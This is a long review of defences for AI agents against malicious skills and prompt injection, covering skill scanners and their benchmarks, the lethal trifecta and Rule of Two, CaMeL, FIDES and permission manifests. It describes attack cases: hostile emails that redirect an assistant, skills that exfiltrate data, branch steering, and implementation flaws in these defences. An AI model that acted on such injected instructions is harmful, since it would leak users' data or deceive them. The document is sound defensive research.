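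Some scanners also trace data through a skill's code, which can reveal a script that reads an access key and sends it to an outside server. But legitimate tools can also read a key and send it to an outside server, and a skill written only in prose has no code to trace.

A scanner can use a language model to check whether a skill's instructions and scripts, taken together, fit its stated purpose. Network access makes sense for a skill that publishes websites, but less so for one that formats documents. In tests by Ou and colleagues, scanners that used a model took 7 to 97 seconds per skill. Prompt injection in the skill can also mislead the scanner's model, a weakness that fixed rules don't have.

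The most direct method is to run the skill in a sandbox and watch what it does, as Liu and colleagues did. This can confirm that a suspicious instruction leads to a harmful action, but only if the action happens during the test. Many of the skills they flagged had triggers that did not fire before the test ended.

In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) measured how much a sandbox helps. They gave the same language model increasing amounts of evidence about 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a scanner catches most malicious skills and most of its alarms are correct. The model scored 0.70 with the skills' content alone, 0.85 with the sandbox record added, and 0.89 with pattern matches added as well. The full system caught 68 of the 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged five of the 60 harmless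 ones.

### ClawHub's own screening

According to OpenClaw, ClawHub added NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, to its screening of skills in June 2026. Each new version of a skill now goes through VirusTotal, a set of fixed rules and SkillSpector, which combines rules with a model's reading of the instructions. ClawScan, an AI agent built on OpenAI's Codex, then weighs the three results along with the skill's origin and moderation history, and rates the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. A SkillSpector warning does not automatically block a skill.

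Koc and colleagues report that ClawScan rated 61.9% of the 67,453 skills in their data clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% (206 skills) malicious. "Suspicious" means that someone should review the skill before trusting it. One skill with this rating was a genuine remote control for Roku devices, published by a known OpenClaw maintainer, that did not properly disclose other ways it could receive commands. It is useful to know about such undisclosed routes, but a warning that appears on more than a third of a marketplace's skills is easy to ignore.

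The three scanners rarely flagged the same skills. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of the skills, VirusTotal 7.7% and the fixed rules 6.6%, but only 468 skills were flagged by all three. OpenClaw attributes this to each scanner looking for a different kind of risk. It points out that VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills, while SkillSpector flagged only 14.

This comparison is misleading. Koc and colleagues mention that the other 192 malicious skills had no SkillSpector result, so SkillSpector flagged every malicious skill that had one. VirusTotal's figure may also be too favourable, because ClawScan receives VirusTotal's result before it classifies skills as malicious. An independent test would need people to label the skills without seeing any scanner's output, and Koc and colleagues have proposed adding such labels.

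Outsiders can now help improve ClawHub's skill scanner. OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) is a public version of the scanner, with a setting that OpenClaw says matches what ClawHub runs. A researcher who finds a malicious skill on ClawHub can report it privately and propose a change to that setting. The maintainers check accepted proposals against part of SkillTrustBench, a public collection of labelled skills.

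### Malicious code and malicious prose

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, June 2026) is the largest of these tests to check its samples by running them. The researchers had a language model write malicious skills by combining known attacks with real, harmless skills. A coding agent then used each one in a sandbox, and the researchers kept the 3,214 of 3,757 that passed their check for the intended behaviour. They added 703 malicious skills from public sources and 27 from the test files of existing scanners. For harmless examples, they took 4,000 of the most downloaded skills on ClawHub.

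The check was stricter for code than for prose. A malicious program leaves a record of the files and servers it used, but a malicious instruction may affect only what the agent writes, so a language model usually had to judge the result. The check also accepted skills whose instructions the agent had noticed and refused to follow. Some of the prose attacks in the benchmark may therefore never have worked.

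The table shows four of the 12 scanner configurations the researchers tested. The company Sentry makes software for tracking errors in programs.

| Scanner | Malicious code caught | Malicious prose caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a model | 99.8% | 97.6% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with a model | 96.5% | 83.1% | 36.6% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2% | 74.8% | 15.5% |
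| Cisco, fixed rules only | 46.9% | 18.7% | 9.6% |

All four scanners were worse at catching attacks written in prose than attacks written in code, though the difference for Sentry's was small. Guo and colleagues write in their summary that the strongest scanner "collapses" on prose attacks, but their own results contradict this. Sentry's scanner caught at least 91% of every type of malicious behaviour, but it also flagged almost a quarter of the harmless skills. Cisco's and Tencent's did worst on skills that slip biased or false content into an agent's answers, catching about a third of them. The money-radar skill did this kind of harm by turning financial advice into referral links.

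VirusTotal caught only 21.6% of the malicious skills overall, but 87.9% of the 703 from public sources. Most of those 703 delivered conventional malware, and two accounts had published 81% of them. Many had also appeared in public reports, giving antivirus companies time to learn to recognise them. VirusTotal flagged just four of the 4,000 harmless skills, partly because the researchers chose skills that had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal.

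*SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, August 2026) tested how much a scanner can find without using a language model or running the skill. The researchers made 266 malicious skills covering 16 types of attack. Their scanner caught 26 of the 28 that stole data, but only five of the 12 that used prompt injection, and all five contained code. It caught none of the 11 that destroyed files, because legitimate clean-up scripts use the same commands. These groups are small. With only 12 examples, the true detection rate for prompt injection could be anywhere from about 15% to 72%.

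Ou and colleagues found a similar pattern in September when they ran eight scanner configurations on MalSkillBench. Seven of them had a lower F1 score on skills without code than on skills with code in one programming language. Their own scanner, SkillLite, scored 0.82 on skills without code and 0.91 on those with it.

### Why false alarms are common

Legitimate skills often do things that look dangerous. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* cites Anthropic's Office skills, which include a script that changes how another program loads its code. Malware often does this too, but the script probably does it for a harmless technical reason.

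When Cisco's scanner used a language model, its false-alarm rate was 23% in *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and 67% in the test by Truong-Le and colleagues. The first test used a strong OpenAI model and the second a much smaller one, and they also covered different skills. The scanner's false-alarm rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which model the scanner used.

Combining methods can reduce false alarms. MalSkills, a scanner that Wang and colleagues introduced in March 2026, records sensitive actions in all of a skill's files and traces how data moves between them. A language model then judges whether the connected actions amount to an attack. In a test on 100 malicious and 100 harmless skills, MalSkills caught 92 of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged five of the harmless ones. Without the language model's judgement, it caught 82 and wrongly flagged 49.

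SkillLite also separates finding evidence from judging it. Fixed rules collect suspicious actions, and a model small enough to run on a company's own computer checks whether the skill's purpose explains them. SkillLite flagged about 5% of harmless skills on each of three benchmarks. It caught 96.1% of the malicious skills in SkillTrustBench and 86.9% in MalSkillBench, but only 73.7% of the 157 real ones that Liu and colleagues had confirmed. Ou and colleagues gave most of the competing scanners the same small model, which may have put those designed for stronger models at a disadvantage.

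*SkillSentry* (2026) shows the value of running the skill. On SkillTrustBench, its scanner caught 96.1% of harmful skills, almost the same share as Cisco's scanner when that used a model. But Cisco's scanner also flagged 53.7% of the harmless skills, while SkillSentry rarely rejected one. The scanners' designers measured all these low false-alarm rates themselves, so the rates need independent checks.

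A scanner can also do well on familiar skills and badly on new ones. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained simple text classifiers on skills from several public collections. A classifier scored as high as 0.93 out of 1 when it had seen other skills from the same collections, but the same classifier scored 0.67 on collections it had never seen. There it still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills, but it also flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. It had apparently learned to treat unfamiliar skills as dangerous, which would make it unreliable for a marketplace that receives thousands of new skills.

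### What an alarm means when malicious skills are rare

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms if nearly all the skills it checks are harmless. Suppose a scanner catches 95% of malicious skills, wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and checks 100,000 skills. If 0.16% are malicious, as Liu and colleagues found in their large collection, there are 160 malicious skills and 99,840 harmless ones:

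Correct alarms: 0.95 × 160 = 152

False alarms: 0.05 × 99,840 = 4,992

Share of alarms that are correct: 152 ÷ (152 + 4,992) ≈ 3%

If 12% are malicious, as on ClawHub at the height of ClawHavoc, the same scanner gives 11,400 correct alarms and 4,400 false ones, so about 72% of its alarms are correct. This share is higher than in the first case only because more of the skills are malicious.

In the first case, a marketplace that removed every flagged skill would remove 33 skills by honest authors for each malicious one. Checking the alarms by hand, at ten minutes each, would take about 860 hours. The scanner would still help someone choosing a skill, because only eight malicious skills would remain among the 94,856 that passed. The chance of picking a malicious skill at random would fall from 1 in 625 to about 1 in 12,000.

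Wang and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect when they ran MalSkills on 150,108 skills from seven marketplaces. It flagged 620 skills, which the researchers reviewed by hand, confirming 400 as malicious. About 65% of its alarms were correct, compared with 95% on their benchmark, where half the skills were malicious.

If MalSkills had flagged 5% of harmless skills, as it did on the benchmark, it would have raised about 7,500 false alarms instead of 220, and the drop would have been far larger. The harmless skills in the benchmark were popular ones from ClawHub, and popular skills may do more risky-looking things than the average skill. The researchers did not review the skills that MalSkills passed, so nobody knows how many malicious ones it missed.

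A marketplace could reduce false alarms by acting only when several tools agree, but it would miss more attacks. Guo and colleagues tested this with a skill scanner, a malicious-package detector and a prompt-injection detector. When all three had to agree, the false-alarm rate fell below 2%, but the combination caught only about 36% of the malicious skills. A marketplace would do better to treat an alarm as a reason for closer inspection, by a slower scanner or a person, than as proof that the skill is malicious.

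### Whether imperfect screening is worth having

In June 2026, Trail of Bits got its test skills past every public scanner it tried. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) points out that skills that look harmless individually can do harm together, but most scanners check them one at a time.

Scanner makers reply that screening removes crude attacks and makes the rest harder. OpenClaw says that VirusTotal's results let it flag skills containing known malware and ban their publishers automatically. An attacker then needs a new account and malware that antivirus engines do not recognise. OpenClaw calls traditional malware scanning "a relatively solved problem" but says that identifying agent-specific risks is not.

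VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the malware-delivering skills that Guo and colleagues collected from public sources. There is less evidence about how much time or money attackers spend. None of these tests measured it, and Unit 42 found malicious skills on ClawHub that reused an old trick months after screening began.

Trail of Bits accepts that better scanners will help "at the margins", but advises organisations to use curated lists of skills instead of public marketplaces. Curators can still use scanners to decide which skills need the closest reading. Ordinary users often see only a "pass" beside a skill's name. A pass makes it less likely that the skill contains known malware, but it is weak evidence that the written instructions are safe.

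## System designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

Models trained to recognise hostile text sometimes miss it, and so do scanners. Developers can also build the surrounding software so that the model cannot carry out the harmful action even when an attacker fools it.

Suppose a user tells an email assistant, "Read my unread mail and send Anna the invoice total." One of the unread messages comes from an attacker, who might use it to make the assistant forward the whole inbox to an outside address, or send Anna a false total so that she pays too much. A well-designed system can reliably prevent the forwarding, but preventing the false total is much harder.

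### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advises people never to give an agent private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out all at once, the combination that made EchoLeak possible. The invoice request needs the first two, so it is more practical to restrict sending, for example by letting the assistant send only to people in the user's address book. The hostile message might still fool the model, but the assistant could not send the inbox to a stranger.

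Willison distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. He also notes that users often create the dangerous combination by connecting tools from several developers, and that no single developer can prevent this.

Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI released for ChatGPT in June 2026, limits network requests that could carry data to an attacker, according to Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*. OpenAI says injected text can still make an answer inaccurate. Willison approves of the mode because ordinary software enforces the limits, but he infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not give robust protection.

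It is hard to find every route by which data can leave. Claude's tool for fetching web pages was meant to open only addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned. In July 2026 Ayush Paul showed that it also followed links on pages it had already fetched, which was enough to leak a user's name, city and employer. Anthropic has since removed that permission. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval, and opening such a message could load outside images and leak data through them. Even an assistant that can write only to Anna would need a check on what its messages contain.

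The trifecta rule addresses data theft. An agent that can't send data out could still delete files on an attacker's instructions, and the rule doesn't keep the invoice total accurate.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
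- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state includes deleting a file or making a payment, so the rule covers more kinds of harm than the trifecta. If a task needs all three properties, a person must supervise the agent, or another reliable check must approve its actions.

Meta's main example is also an email assistant. Without A, the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, which blocks the hostile message but also an invoice from a new supplier. Without B, it cannot do the task because it has no real mail to read. With C restricted, it can send mail only to trusted recipients, or after the user has checked the draft. Restricting C suits the invoice request best. An agent can also change which of these capabilities it has during a session. For example, it can browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens private files.

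Meta's original diagram marked every pair of properties as safe. Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that an agent with properties A and C can do harm even without private data. One of the rule's designers agreed, changed the diagram, and described the rule as a minimum requirement. Meta warns that users may approve actions without reading them. It also says the rule does not address false information in an agent's answers, so an assistant that follows the rule could still give Anna a false total.

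### Six design patterns

The two rules specify which powers to keep apart, but not how to build a useful agent under that restriction. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six designs for such agents. Its principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

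In the action-selector pattern, the model uses the user's request to choose from a fixed list of actions and never sees the result. For the invoice request, a developer would need to have already written an action that finds unread invoices, adds them up and emails the total to a contact. Because the model never reads the hostile message, the message cannot instruct it, but a fake invoice could still be included in the total. This pattern also removes most of a language model's flexibility.

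In a **plan-then-execute** design, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any mail, here reading the unread messages and then writing to Anna. The hostile message cannot add a call that forwards the inbox, but it can still control what the assistant writes to Anna, for example by changing the total or adding private details from other messages. Even a short plan can be dangerous if its tools are broad. An agent limited to finding and moving files could be tricked into moving sensitive ones to a public network drive.

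In the **map-reduce** design, a separate model reads each message and may return only a restricted answer, such as a number. Ordinary software checks that each answer is a number and adds them up. A hostile message can change its own contribution to the total, but it cannot affect how the other models read the other messages.

**Dual LLM.** *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted email. A quarantined model reads the email but has no tools, and its answer is stored under a name such as $total. The privileged model can issue a call that sends $total to Anna without seeing its value. Ordinary software fills in the value when it makes the call. A hostile email can still change that value. If the value can be any text, it could contain private information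 or a new injection aimed at Anna's own assistant.

In the **code-then-execute** design, the model writes a program that calls tools and sends untrusted text to quarantined models. A program can have loops and conditions, so it can handle more complicated tasks than a list of calls. A hostile message can influence the values in the program and, if a condition depends on the message, which branch the program takes.

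**Context minimisation** addresses hostile text in the user's own request, such as text copied from an attacker's website. The system turns the request into a specific query, then deletes the request from the context before the model writes up the results. The copied text can influence the query but not the write-up. The pattern does not protect against the message in the inbox, because that arrives with the results.

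Beurer-Kellner and colleagues applied the patterns to ten kinds of application. They think an email assistant would lose little by planning before it reads messages, because strangers' messages should rarely determine which actions it takes. But they think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while these agents depend on current language models.

### How CaMeL handles the request

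The dual LLM pattern has a weakness if the agent has to find the recipient's address in untrusted text. Suppose the recipient, Anna, is not in the user's address book and the agent must get her address from the user's email. The privileged model can plan the right steps, but a hostile message may cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues identified this weakness in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and introduced a Google DeepMind system, CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning), to fix it. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) called the system the first credible defence he had seen that did not simply add more AI.

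CaMeL's planner is a privileged model that reads the user's request but not the mail. It writes a program in a restricted version of Python. For the invoice request, the program might look like this:

```
mail = get_unread_emails()
total = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Add up the invoices in [mail]", output_schema=float)
anna = find_contact("Anna")
send_email(recipient=anna, subject="Invoice total", body=total)
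```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the mail without showing it to the planner, then passes it to the quarantined model, which has no tools and must return a number.

The interpreter also tags every value with its source and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, though they work more like labels than like Hardy's capabilities, which give a program authority to use a file. The total inherits the mail's tags, which show that outsiders may have influenced it. Anna's address comes from the user's contacts and counts as trusted.

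Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the tool, its inputs and their tags, then allows or denies the call. A simple policy might allow an email only if the recipient's address is trusted. Anna's address from the contacts would pass, but if the address was extracted from the mail, the system could block the message or ask the user to approve it.

A policy about who may read each value could block even the harmless version of the task. If only the user may read the unread mail, the same restriction applies to the total derived from it, so the agent cannot send the total to Anna. The user plainly wants her to have it, but the tags do not record this. The policy's author has to decide when a direct request should override the tags.

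This design also has a privacy benefit. The company that runs the planner sees only the request, and a smaller quarantined model could read the mail on the user's own computer.

### What CaMeL guarantees

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that CaMeL's guarantees assume the user's request, the system prompt and the output of some tools can be trusted. Under those assumptions, untrusted text cannot rewrite the planner's program, so it cannot add a line that forwards the inbox. The interpreter also blocks any call that violates a policy, but this works only if the tags and policies are correct and the interpreter tracks every value properly. CaMeL does not guarantee that the quarantined model will add up the invoices correctly.

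A planner can also write a program that lets untrusted text choose actions. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested CaMeL on a task that involved reading a file and following its instructions. The planner wrote a loop that matched each instruction in the file to a tool. With policies switched off, an attacker who controlled the file could choose the actions without changing the program.

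Garby and colleagues also found errors in how the interpreter tracks data. Inserting an untrusted value into longer text made the interpreter treat it as trusted. In some programs, a secret could influence a variable without changing that variable's tags. CaMeL also retried failed programs outside the part of the system that tracks data, so repeated attempts could gradually reveal a secret. These flaws do not undermine the basic design, but they show how hard it is to implement without a formal proof, which CaMeL lacked. Its designers called formalisation a "crucial direction" for future work.

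### How FIDES handles the request

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system. Its planner chooses one tool call at a time instead of writing a complete program, so it can use what it has learned to choose the next step. FIDES uses information-flow control, meaning it labels data by source and secrecy and blocks actions based on those labels.

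Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, such as the set of people who may read it. When FIDES combines data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. If the user, Anna and Ben may read one message, and the user, Ben and Chloe may read another, a summary of both is open only to people on both lists:

{user, Anna, Ben} ∩ {user, Ben, Chloe} = {user, Ben}

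If either message is untrusted, so is the summary.

The planner's context has labels as well. In a basic version of this approach, reading the unread mail makes the whole context untrusted, and a policy may then stop the agent from sending anything for the rest of the task. FIDES avoids this by hiding any data that would make the context's label stricter. The planner sees a placeholder instead, and can complete the invoice request in three steps:

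1. It calls the mail tool and receives a placeholder for the untrusted contents.
2. It asks a quarantined model to add up the invoices, and the result goes into a second placeholder.
3. It asks to send the value of the second placeholder to Anna.

Before the third step, FIDES checks its policies. One basic policy allows a consequential action only if everything that influenced it is trusted. Applied strictly, this would block the email, because the total comes from outsiders' messages. A more precise version requires only that the decision to send and the choice of recipient be trusted, so it would allow the email. Another policy allows data to be sent only to people authorised to read it. This could stop Anna's email, as in CaMeL, but a developer can choose to allow a disclosure as intentional when the decision to make it came from a trusted context.

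Some tasks require the planner to learn something from the mail before it acts. If the user wants to contact Anna only when there is an invoice, the quarantined model can answer yes or no. The hostile message might change that answer, but a single yes or no cannot carry an instruction. A policy can therefore let the planner see and act on the answer while keeping the rest of the message hidden.

The formal guarantee for confidentiality is called explicit secrecy. Suppose *d*₁ and *d*₂ are two versions of the stored data that have the same public information but may have different secrets. Let *g* be the combined effect of the tool calls in a run that starts from *d*₁. Explicit secrecy requires that

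if *d*₁ =ₗ *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) =ₗ *g*(*d*₂)

where =ₗ means that the public information is the same. In other words, repeating the same tool calls with different secrets would produce the same public result, so none of the calls can have copied a secret into public data.

The guarantee does not cover information revealed by which calls the agent makes. If the assistant writes to Anna only when an invoice exists, she can infer from receiving an email that there is one. Costa and colleagues chose not to prevent such leaks because doing so would block almost any public action after the agent had read a secret. The proof treats the model as deterministic, and in practice the protection depends on correct labels, trusted tool descriptions and a trusted user request.

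### Security and usefulness on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. An unprotected agent based on GPT-4o carried out 152 injections, excluding cases the researchers found the benchmark had misjudged. FIDES carried out 21 with its policy checks off and none with them on.

The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack. The averages give each of the four settings equal weight.

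| Setting | Unprotected agent | Same agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

FIDES completed more tasks than the basic agent with the same kind of protection, except in travel, where the policies rarely interfered with the basic agent. But it completed far fewer than the unprotected agent. Costa and colleagues call the loss of usefulness "modest" and report a gap of only 6.3% with a stronger OpenAI model, o1. They measured that gap with the policy checks off, so it excludes much of the loss caused by the security guarantee. With the checks on, o1 raised FIDES's score in travel from 41% to 68%, which suggests that better planners can recover some of the loss.

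The CaMeL paper says the system "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Garby and colleagues got weaker results when they reran CaMeL on the benchmark's 16 banking tasks with two newer models.

| CaMeL on banking tasks | Policies off | Policies on |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed with GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| Tasks completed with MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Successful attacks, both models | 5 of 622 runs | 0 of 588 runs |

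The attack totals include only runs that finished. Separating the planner from the mail or files it handles stopped nearly all the attacks. The policies stopped the rest but also blocked many legitimate tasks. These results may understate the policies' value, because in about two-thirds of the test cases the attack needed a tool that the user's task did not, so a fixed program was enough to stop it. An attacker who knew the design would concentrate on the other third. The estimates of usefulness are also imprecise because they come from only 16 tasks. In addition, the researchers were comparing CaMeL with their own system.

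### Cost, and agents that use a screen

CaMeL writes programs that are longer than ordinary tool requests, and *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than defences that only filter text or add a prompt. The overhead also depends on how often the system calls its planner. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The adapted CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, while the adapted FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it sent the planner the full history at every step. Costa and colleagues had not tried to make FIDES efficient, and the difference would probably be smaller for the invoice request, which needs only a few calls.

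Planning in advance is much harder when the agent uses a screen. An unprotected agent looks at the screen before each click, but CaMeL's planner must not see anything an attacker could control. Foerster and colleagues had the planner write a plan with branches for everything that might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. The plans averaged 41.1 tool calls, compared with 4.9 on AgentDojo.

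The paper reports that this approach kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance. That figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection, and it counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt per task, the protected agent completed 28.4% of them. The lower figure matters more to a user who wants the invoice total sent once.

Foerster and colleagues also found an attack that works without changing the agent's plan. They placed a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, and the agent clicked it because its plan included a step for handling cookie notices. They call this branch steering, since the attacker chooses among branches the planner has already written. It is hard to write a policy for such an agent because a click can do anything from closing a window to making a payment. Checking the page's code and asking a second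 model each failed to stop some of these attacks.

### Successors in 2026

CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so an agent might do most of a long task before a policy blocks the last step. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It converts the program into a map of its possible states and tests the map against rules. A rule for the invoice request could be

**AG**(call_send_email ⇒ recipient_trusted)

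where **AG** means "in every state, on every possible path". If a path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT describes it to the planner, which tries to repair the program. Rules can also require something to happen eventually, such as closing every security ticket that the agent opens. CaMeLoT simplifies loops in order to check them, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

To supply the missing proof, Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every value carries a label. They used the proof checker Lean to verify that programs in the language respect those labels. They also gave planners a command, "endorse", that marks a piece of untrusted data as acceptable to act on. The planner must decide where to use it before reading any untrusted data.

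Their agent, Randori, completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, twice the share that CaMeL completed with its policies on. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs across three models. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The proof does not establish which data the planner should endorse. When the researchers removed the endorse command, Randori blocked this attack but completed fewer ordinary tasks.

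*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several agents working together. It notes that developers must describe the format of each tool's output in advance, because the planner writes its program before seeing any output. This also applies to a single agent, and developers have to do it only once for each set of tools.

### FIDES in a Microsoft product

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that FIDES hides untrusted tool results by default and sends them to a quarantined model. If the agent requests a tool call that violates a policy, the application can block it or ask a person to approve it.

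Developers have to label each data source themselves, and the framework treats any unlabelled source as trusted and public. If the invoice assistant's developer forgot to label the mail tool, the hostile message would count as trusted. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse this default. Reversing it would be safer, because a forgotten label would then cause a blocked call that the developer would notice, instead of a gap that only an attacker might find.

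### Who writes the policies

The CaMeL paper acknowledges that someone has to write and maintain the system's policies. A company can reasonably do this for one email assistant, but few individuals could do it for a dozen tools they have connected themselves. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he struggles to think through such policies. He hopes for good defaults and a clear interface.

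General policies can reduce the work. Costa and colleagues needed only three for all the AgentDojo tools. CaMeLoT can use a model to turn a written requirement into a formal rule, though a mistranslation could leave the wrong rule in force. Existing safeguards help less than they may seem to. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox allows outgoing mail, an injected prompt can make the agent send private data in a plausible email. A policy can distinguish that email from a legitimate one by where the data and the address came from.

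Many of these systems ask the user when a policy blocks a call, but people often approve things they shouldn't. Willison describes an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers saw one permission request replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. Claude Code's auto mode, which uses AI to judge actions, would have blocked 89%. In a separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models running in auto mode. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but he wants more independent evidence and still prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

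The study is a good reason to ask users for approval only rarely. An invoice assistant that asks only when a recipient is unknown would interrupt the user much less than one that asks before every email, and its warnings would be more likely to get attention.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

A user might instead say, "Do whatever Anna asks in her latest email." The planner cannot list the steps in advance because they are in the email. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data dependent. They classify 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 42.9% of its Slack tasks this way, but only 5% of its office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks. How much usefulness an agent loses under these designs therefore depends heavily on its job.

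Designers have two main replies. FIDES can let a quarantined model choose from a short list of approved actions, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding a message. This works if the developer can anticipate what Anna might ask for. Foerster and colleagues argue that many tasks depend less on new information than they seem to, because a capable planner can prepare for the likely possibilities. Their results only partly support this, because the agent failed many tasks on its first attempt.

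Some of the lost usefulness is unavoidable, because an agent that makes whatever payment a file describes lets anyone who can edit the file choose the payment. Costa and colleagues intended FIDES to block several banking tasks of this kind, so a benchmark that counts them as failures overstates the harm to users. Skills raise the same difficulty in ordinary use.

### When the total is false

The hostile message might cause the quarantined model to report a total of €9,000 instead of €900. CaMeL and FIDES could both send this figure to Anna without breaking a rule, because the user asked for the email and Anna is the right recipient. FIDES could require the total itself to be trusted, but the assistant could then never report a total based on invoices from outsiders.

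The designers generally accept that their systems cannot prevent such deception. Garby and colleagues observe that four independent systems, including CaMeL and FIDES, failed to prevent similar cases in their tests. They conclude that information-flow control has reached its limit there, because the software can identify a claim's source but not whether the claim is true.

The designs still reduce the harm. If the quarantined model can return only a number, the attacker cannot use the email to send Anna private information or a persuasive message. The damage depends on what she does with the number. If she checks it against the invoices, she will probably notice the error. If her assistant pays automatically, it needs a policy that blocks payments based on untrusted amounts. It must also treat the user's email as untrusted, because an ordinary email has no labels showing that a stranger influenced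 the total.

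## Limiting what an installed skill can do

CaMeL and similar designs keep an agent safe by taking its plan from the user's request, so untrusted text cannot change the plan. But a skill is meant to change the plan. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* gives the example of a deploy skill that has Claude run an application's tests, build the application and push it to a server. Suppose a user downloads a similar skill from a stranger and types "Deploy my site". The request doesn't list the steps, so a planner that isn't allowed to read the skill has to guess them, and the skill is useless. If the planner is allowed to read the skill, the stranger writes the plan and can add a step that copies the customer database.

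Developers have therefore looked for ways to restrict what an agent can do while it follows a skill.

### The allowed-tools field

In Claude Code, the "allowed-tools" field in a skill's header lists tools that Claude can use without asking the user. Despite its name, the field leaves every other tool available under the usual rules. The skill's author writes the list and can use it to give the skill broad access, as Anthropic warns. Claude Code applies the field even when it runs unattended in a folder that nobody has marked as trusted.

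A skill's allowed-tools field can also approve commands that run before the model has read the skill. Claude Code never asks the user about these commands. It checks them against the permission rules and normally refuses to load the skill if no rule allows them, but the allowed-tools field can grant that permission. Users can block particular commands with their own rules, which override the field. A company can disable such commands altogether, and since version 2.1.282 it can make Claude Code ignore the allowed-tools field in personal and project skills.

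Another field, "disallowed-tools", does remove tools while a skill is active. Authors can use it to prevent accidents, but a malicious one will leave it out. The restriction also ends when the user sends the next message, but the skill's text stays in the context. Claude may therefore be able to carry out an instruction in the next turn that it couldn't carry out before.

### A list of permissions for each skill

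Phones have a stricter system, in which an app must declare what it needs and the operating system blocks everything else. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapts Android's version to skills. Each skill comes with a manifest, a file that lists permissions such as reading files or sending data to a website. The manifest can allow an action, forbid it or require the user's approval, and can limit a permission to certain folders.

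SkillGuard checks each tool call before the agent makes it. A single shell command can do several things, so a small AI agent first works out which permissions the command and its scripts would need. If any of them is missing from the skill's manifest, SkillGuard blocks the command. In one test, an attacker had added a "backup" step to a skill for editing Word documents, and the backup script sent the document to an outside server. SkillGuard blocked the script because the manifest did not include sending data, so it did not have to judge whether the backup was legitimate.

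The researchers tested three agents on 50 skills from SKILL-INJECT, the benchmark of instructions planted in skills. The table shows results without and then with SkillGuard.

| Agent and model | Context-dependent attacks that succeeded | Plainly harmful attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78%, 54% | 56%, 36% | 92.9%, 92.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 24%, 6% | 48%, 14% | 97.6%, 78.0% |
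| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 4%, 2% | 6%, 4% | 70.7%, 70.7% |
| All three | 35.3%, 20.7% | 36.7%, 18.0% | 87.1%, 80.6% |

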